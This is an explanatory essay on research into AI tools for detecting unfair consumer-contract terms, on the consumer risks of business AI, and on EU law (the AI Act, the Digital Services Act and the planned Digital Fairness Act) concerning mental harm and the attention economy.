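Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, by training it further on the labelled clauses. It reached an F1 of 0.892, well above the ensemble's 0.806. But they had balanced the data so that about half of the clauses were unfair, while the real share is about 11%. BERT's scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one fair clause in nine. This matters more in an average contract, which has about 167 fair sentences and 21 unfair ones. At the same error rates, BERT would correctly flag about 19 of the unfair sentences and wrongly flag about 19 of the fair ones. It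 would find two more unfair clauses than the ensemble, but with about 15 more false alarms.

The same researchers also tested several OpenAI models on data with close to the real share of unfair clauses, giving them a description of the kinds of unfair clause but no labelled examples. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.893 and a precision of 0.293, and o3-mini had 0.913 and 0.427. In the average contract, o3-mini would find about 19 of the 21 unfair clauses but flag about 45 sentences in total. A lawyer who wants to miss as few unfair clauses as possible might accept that, since 45 sentences are far fewer than 188.

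Juttu and colleagues also ran BERT on 937 clauses from other websites, and it flagged 188 of them, or about 20%. Without people to check the flags, this is weak evidence that these sites treat consumers worse than the big platforms do. With the error rates from the balanced test, BERT would flag about 185 clauses even if only 11% were unfair.

Lee and colleagues used a larger version of the data, with 20,417 clauses and nine categories. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for fair and unfair clauses. This average can't be compared directly with the 2019 score because fair clauses are common and easy to recognise.

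| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B with a simple question | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B with the best automatically improved question | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Accuracy and macro F1 together imply an F1 on unfair clauses alone of roughly 0.73 for LEGAL-BERT and 0.62 for the SVM, so the newer method is clearly better on the same test. The ensemble's 0.806 comes from different clauses and isn't directly comparable. Llama's improvement shows how much results depend on the instructions. The first prompt only asked whether a clause was fair to the consumer, and a search procedure then rewrote it repeatedly in response to the model's mistakes.

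More capable models have not done much better on a related test. In *KDASO*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an unfair-terms task with the same eight categories, based on LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.8 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 87.2, and all the other systems scored between 82 and 87. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.2 and GPT-4o scored 28.3. Better reasoning apparently helps little with the unfair-terms task, perhaps because the remaining errors concern the annotators' cutoffs for unfairness. For example, they always gave unilateral changes a 2, which a model can't deduce from the text of a clause.

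### What the contracts contain

In *AI in search of unfairness* (2022), Lagioia and Jabłonowska used the CLAUDETTE software to compare terms across markets, including clauses on termination, content removal and arbitration. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), researchers annotated the terms of generative AI services and argued that these terms are probably unbalanced and contrary to good faith, and therefore potentially unfair to consumers.

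Pałka's own survey with Wiśniewska concerned a newer law, the Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 1 January 2022. It gives consumers remedies when digital content or a digital service does not conform to the contract. If a company promises 100 gigabytes of storage and supplies 50, the consumer can demand the rest. According to the Jagiellonian University, the study aimed to find out how far the directive had influenced market practice and improved consumer protection.

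In the version published in the *Yearbook of European Law*, Wiśniewska and Pałka report that 28% of the 100 terms of service they studied do not describe the digital content on offer. Many of the others describe it only in extremely vague terms. A consumer can hardly show that a service falls short of its description if there is none. The directive also has an "objective" test, based on what consumers can reasonably expect from content of that type, but Wiśniewska and Pałka argue that this may reduce legal certainty online. It is hard to say what people can reasonably expect from a social network that changes every few months.

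The contracts also often failed to give users a right to retrieve their content or protection against the provider deleting it. Wiśniewska and Pałka therefore suggest supplementing existing enforcement with oversight by public authorities, like that in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Their main figure describes contracts under the directive, but measuring how much the directive changed them would require the same figure for earlier versions.

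The survey partly supports Pałka's 2018 claim that platforms' terms often contain no promise by the provider. The 28% of contracts that don't describe what the company offers fit the claim well, and those with vague descriptions fit it to some extent. But most of the contracts do describe the offering, so the claim is too broad for terms of service in general.

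## Policy work on AI, consumer protection and mental harm

CLAUDETTE used AI to help consumers, while ARTSY, the other EUI project, studied the AI that businesses use on them. Pałka worked with others on ARTSY and on the papers about consumer-empowering AI, meaning AI tools that serve consumers and their organisations. He was the sole author of a critique of the AI Act, a chapter on psychological harm, and the work that first set out the theory of mental costs.

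### What businesses do with AI

The ARTSY team set up an "AI Observatory" to document applications that companies were developing for actual use. Jabłonowska and colleagues covered seven sectors: finance and insurance, information services, energy, retail, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and legal services. They then analysed the same material by four uses that recur across sectors: generating knowledge, making decisions automatically, advertising, and running personal digital assistants. The report ends with 25 research questions instead of a draft law.

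In *Before machines consume the consumers* (2018), a short summary of the project, Palka, Jabłonowska and colleagues name three risks. Personalised marketing may unduly influence consumers, targeted ads and prices may deny some of them access to goods and services, and chatbots may give them worse information. Such practices are difficult for regulators to address because they are hard to see and often cost each person little. A firm that overcharges a million customers by 50 cents gains €500,000, but no customer has much reason to sue.

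The ARTSY Project team advised lawmakers to proceed case by case, arguing that no single solution can work because there is no single "AI challenge". For personalised pricing, for example, lawmakers would first have to decide whether the practice is wrong in itself, or only for some goods or some people. They could then consider remedies such as personalised price caps. The team also suggested rules on which uses of data are lawful in which markets, an idea that Pałka developed alone in his 2020 article on the social costs of data management.

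The observatory could show that an application existed, but not how common it was. The team found it unclear how widespread advanced price discrimination was, and noted reports that a large online marketplace had gone back to its old prices after customers objected. The EU later chose a milder remedy than price caps, and since 2022 traders have had to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

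### AI on the consumer's side

In *Consumer protection requires artificial intelligence*, Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2019) base their case for consumer-empowering AI on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of countervailing power. Galbraith argued that the main defence against economic power is power on the other side, such as that of a trade union facing a large employer. They add that when traders' power comes partly from AI, the opposing side needs AI too.

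The group supports new legislation but doesn't think it is enough, for reasons that Lippi and colleagues explain in *The Force Awakens*. Agencies lack the staff to read every contract, and they can't monitor personalised advertising because only the advertiser and the person targeted know which ad was shown. Consumers often don't know their rights. In 2019, the terms of the meditation app Headspace sent disputes to arbitration but let users opt out by writing to the company within 30 days, which users who never read the clause wouldn't know they could do.

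The article proposes three uses of AI to close this gap. The first is oversight. An agency's software could scan all the terms of service used in a country, and volunteers' phones could collect the ads they receive. The second is helping people exercise their rights. For example, an app could find the Headspace clause and offer to send the opt-out letter. The third goes beyond legal rights and includes comparing prices, summarising reviews and exposing practices that are lawful but unpopular. The article acknowledges that a platform gathering all this information would itself endanger privacy, and suggests managing that risk through careful design.

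Lippi and colleagues accept the objection that consumers already gain a lot from business AI, including free search engines, translation and useful recommendations, but they ask who benefits. A personalised ad for a book the reader enjoys benefits both the reader and the seller, whereas a warning that an ad may be unfair benefits only the reader, so sellers won't supply it. This doesn't show that consumers lose overall from business AI, but the proposal doesn't depend on that.

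The group also doubts that anyone else will pay for such tools. Lawyers have to label the training data by hand, and Lippi and colleagues expect the returns to be too low even if the law allowed class actions and punitive damages. They therefore want governments and foundations to provide the initial funding. But their own examples of existing tools include ad blockers and spam filters, which companies sell because people will pay for a tool that saves them trouble every day. The funding argument is stronger for oversight tools, because everyone benefits when an agency removes an unfair clause, including those who paid nothing.

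Results on the CLAUDETTE data suggest that general-purpose language models have since made the technology much cheaper. A user can paste a contract into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. But the largest AI companies supply these chatbots, so someone who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's terms of service relies on the company that wrote them. Independent tools for consumer organisations still need funding.

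Pałka and Jabłonowska (2025) returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *Consumer law and artificial intelligence*. It keeps the two older themes, the risks of AI used by businesses and the promise of AI that empowers consumers, and adds AI that companies sell to consumers as a product or as part of one. A buyer of a faulty AI assistant needs remedies for the product as well as protection from the seller's marketing. The chapter is mainly a guide to the literature, and its preprint dates from April 2024, two months before the EU adopted the final AI Act.

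### "The Phantom Menace" and the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. That August, Pałka criticised the proposal in a guest lecture at Yale. The abstract, given in Private Law of Data's *The Phantom Menace*, calls the proposal "not only a bad law" but a dangerous one. The Jagiellonian University later listed the paper as a draft under improvement, and it doesn't seem to have come out since.

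The abstract mainly criticizes the proposal for disguising political decisions as technical ones and in effect leaving them to private consultancies and law firms. This criticism fits the adopted Act fairly well, though the private parties are mostly different. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and private standards bodies write the technical standards that providers can follow. A standard on acceptable errors in credit scoring, for example, affects who gets a loan, which is a political question. *The European Union's AI Act*, a handbook chapter on the final text, also finds "good reasons for skepticism" about the law's structure.

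Pałka also predicted that the Act would produce piles of documents that nobody would read and change little in how companies design AI. It is too early to test these predictions because the EU has since amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems by more than a year.

The claim that the law would miss big technology companies is now only partly right. Lawmakers added duties for companies, such as Google, that provide general-purpose AI models like those behind chatbots. But the high-risk list still leaves out most advertising, content ranking and personalised pricing, the uses that matter most in Pałka's work.

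The best-supported criticism of the AI Act is that it would stop member states from regulating what it leaves out. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's primary effect is probably to displace national autonomy over AI. The Act expressly lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, but has no matching clause for consumers. A national parliament therefore has a clearer right to restrict software that manages warehouse staff than to restrict software that sets shoppers' prices.

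### Psychological harm

Pałka published a narrower criticism of the same proposal in "AI, Consumers and Psychological Harm", a chapter in DiMatteo, Poncibó and Howells's *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law* (2024). The proposal banned certain manipulative systems if they caused "physical or psychological harm", but didn't define psychological harm. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the chapter, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Mental Health*, Pałka found no clinical consensus on what the term means. Some scholars use it for severe distress or trauma, while others include sadness, fear or addiction. Companies would therefore choose the definition themselves, and they have a financial reason to choose a narrow one.

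Pałka would instead start from good mental health, which the World Health Organization describes as the ability to cope with stress, work productively and contribute to a community. Regulators could then act against an app that raises the risk of a disorder before anyone becomes ill. This is a better basis for prevention, but it needs a threshold, since a demanding job or a new baby also makes it harder to cope and to work.

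The chapter also considers more modest changes, such as adding advertising and content moderation to the high-risk list. Rules could also depend on the severity of the harm, with strict limits on systems that contribute to eating disorders or self-harm, and age limits or warnings for those that encourage overuse.

According to The Regulatory Review's account of the chapter, a provider would be liable only if it had actually caused harm. The proposal's text also covered systems "likely to cause" harm, so it was somewhat more preventive than this suggests. The adopted Act bans manipulative systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Its preamble mentions psychological health, but the Act doesn't define the term, so Pałka's criticism still applies.

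### Paying with emotions and attention

Most of the harms in that chapter come from free services. Lawyers often say that users give personal data in exchange. In the 2023 Hamburg talk, Pałka called this account incomplete, because a company still has to turn the data into money, usually by selling advertising. Its profit then depends on the price of each ad multiplied by the number it shows.

Suppose a social network earns one cent per ad and shows one ad a minute. A user who opens the app to answer a message and leaves after two minutes brings in two cents. If notifications and an endless feed keep them there for 40 minutes, the network earns 40 cents. It also earns more per ad if the user is in a mood to buy.

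Economists would usually describe the lost time, bad mood and new habit as side effects. Pałka argues that they are also part of the price, since users put up with them in exchange for the service and the company turns them into income. In the talk, he compares this to the way a demon in the television series *The Witcher* enjoys human pain and also feeds on it as a resource.

The comparison works best for attention, which platforms sell. It works for sadness only where sadness raises revenue, for which there is some evidence. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, cite research in which sad or anxious people were willing to pay more for certain goods. A platform may contribute to an eating disorder while pursuing longer visits, but it earns nothing from the disorder itself, so "harm" is the more accurate word.

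Calling these mental costs a price also has a legal disadvantage. Under Directive 93/13, courts generally can't review whether a price is fair if the contract states it in plain language. Companies can't currently rely on this rule because their terms of service don't state such costs. But Pałka and Ilczuk suggest that platforms could openly tell users that they use various tools to keep them looking at ads. If the lost time counted as a price, such a clause might protect the company.

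The attention economy project, Consumer Law and the Attention Economy, develops the theory. The National Science Centre's description lists four research questions:

1. What harms do consumers suffer from services designed to harvest their data and attention, and from constant marketing?
2. What position does consumer law take, openly or implicitly, on the effects of commerce on mental health?
3. How should lawyers change its assumptions, categories and rules to deal with those effects?
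4. What options do lawmakers have, and how do different moral theories judge them?

The project's hypothesis is that consumer law unintentionally helped the attention economy to grow. Consumer law concentrates on prices, free choice and physical safety, so a service that follows its rules can make users miserable without legal consequences. A toy has to meet safety standards before a shop can sell it, but an app has no comparable mental health standard to meet. This describes a gap in the law well, but showing that the gap helped the industry grow would take more evidence, such as a comparison with a country whose law had no such gap.

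Results so far mostly concern the first and fourth questions. The article by Pałka and the psychologist Ilczuk, published in *Internet Policy Review* in January 2026, covers harms and one possible remedy. *The Harmful Nature of the Attention Economy* (Ilczuk, 2026), published in September, classifies harms linked to the design of social media as behavioural (mainly overuse), psychopathological (contributing to mental disorders) and cognitive.

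### The evidence on social media and mental health

Estimates of social media overuse depend heavily on the definition. Pałka and Ilczuk cite an estimate that about 7% of adolescents in 29 countries meet clinical criteria for problematic social media use. In a British survey, 57% of girls and 37% of boys agreed with the statement "I think I'm addicted to social media". Many people evidently use these apps more than they would like without having a disorder.

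Much of the evidence linking social media to depression and anxiety is correlational. The Regulatory Review cites a study by the American Psychological Association in which 41% of the teenagers who used social media most had poor mental health, compared with 23% of those who used it less. Pałka and Ilczuk point out that unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media for comfort.

Experiments can separate the two explanations. Pałka and Ilczuk cite two, from 2018 and 2022, in which people who cut down on social media or took a week off felt better than a control group. Participants in such studies know which group they are in and may report improvements because they expect them. Larger experiments have found small effects. In a study of about 35,000 people, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020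 US election. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A small average effect can still hide serious harm to a minority, and results for adults are weak evidence about children.

The evidence on emotions is weaker than its fame suggests. In a 2014 experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, researchers changed how many positive and negative posts people saw. Pałka and Ilczuk describe this as changing users' emotions, but the researchers counted emotional words in the users' later posts and found differences of around one word in a thousand. Studies of memory and attention also conflict, and one of the best known tested the effect of a smartphone on a desk, not of social media.

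None of these experiments tests Pałka's central claim, that the harm comes from the advertising business model. They compare more use with less use. A direct test would compare a feed that ends with one that doesn't, or a paid version of an app with a free one, and measure users' mental health. The closest evidence is another study Pałka and Ilczuk cite, which found that reducing the amount of toxic content people saw also reduced their engagement. A platform that protects its users from such content may therefore lose money, but the study doesn't measure how much the content harms them.

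### Risk assessments, bans and the forecast

For the law that Pałka and Ilczuk want to use, a plausible risk is enough. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services and reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Pałka and Ilczuk find three "mental goods" in the DSA's list of what platforms must protect:

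| Mental good | What a platform would have to check |
| --- | --- |
| Mental well-being of individuals | Whether its design seriously damages users' lives, for instance their relationships or sense of control |
| Public mental health | Whether its design raises the risk of disorders across the population |
| Mental integrity, a fundamental right | Whether it alters users' mental states without their free and informed consent |

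Unlike the other two, mental integrity can be violated without a bad outcome. An employer who secretly drugs the coffee to make staff think faster violates it even if everyone enjoys the result. On this view, the Facebook experiment was objectionable however small its effects were. But films, sermons and advertisements also alter mental states, and Pałka and Ilczuk admit that the legal texts don't specify which changes violate mental integrity.

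The article proposes visible timers, health warnings, and controls that let users choose what kind of content they see. It would also require platforms to explain why a harm isn't serious enough to need action. Placing this burden on platforms is sensible because they have data that outside researchers generally lack.

In Hamburg, Pałka had said that making firms assess and reduce their own risks "won't work", and named the DSA as an example. The 2026 article maintains part of this criticism. It calls enforcement of the DSA a first step, but concedes that risk regulation neither compensates victims nor decides whether a business model should exist. The practical advantage of enforcing the DSA is that it is already in force. In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, breached the DSA.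 This is very close to what the article recommends, and a final decision that forced TikTok to change its design would count against Pałka's 2023 doubts.

The talk also dismissed bans, even for teenagers, with the remark that cocaine is banned. The comparison is weak because drug dealers hide from the authorities, while social networks have offices, bank accounts and a few well-known apps. Teenagers may still get around a ban by lying about their age. Australia's ban on under-16s holding accounts on major platforms, in force since December 2025, should provide better evidence than the analogy.

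In 2023, Pałka preferred a mix of regulation, contract law and tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, so the 2026 article overstates when it says that the DSA creates no private right to sue. Proving that an app's design caused one person's depression would still be hard. Lexology's *Product liability for psychological harm* (2026) reports that claims over psychological distress are becoming easier to win in the EU and the US. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. They will help somebody with diagnosed depression but not somebody who is only distracted and irritable, so they don't cover many of the mental costs Pałka describes.

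*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a Pigouvian tax on attention capture, which would make companies pay for the harm they impose on others. If a social network earns one cent per minute of use, a tax of one cent for every minute after the first ten would cancel its earnings from the extra time. This would remove the financial incentive to keep people online longer, which risk assessments leave in place. But a tax based on time would treat a long chat with a friend like half an hour of compulsive scrolling, so lawmakers would need a better measure.

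The Hamburg talk included a half-joking forecast that Americans would write a hundred articles about the problem and Europeans a thousand. The Commission would propose an "Online Mental Health Act" in 2026, with risk management plans, new agencies and 8% fines. The EU would adopt it in 2028, nothing would really change, and Europeans would tell the rest of the world to do the same.

No law of that name has appeared, but the Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law meant to cover addictive design, among other things. According to AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, the public consultation ran from 17 July to 24 October 2025. Mental Health Europe (2026), an advocacy group, wants the law to address stress, self-esteem and the steering of users' emotions as well as financial loss, much as Pałka does. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal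 for the last quarter of 2026, so the forecast was close on timing. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption and the AI Act took 38. If proposed at the end of 2026, the Digital Fairness Act would become law in late 2028 at the DSA's pace, or in early 2030 at the AI Act's.
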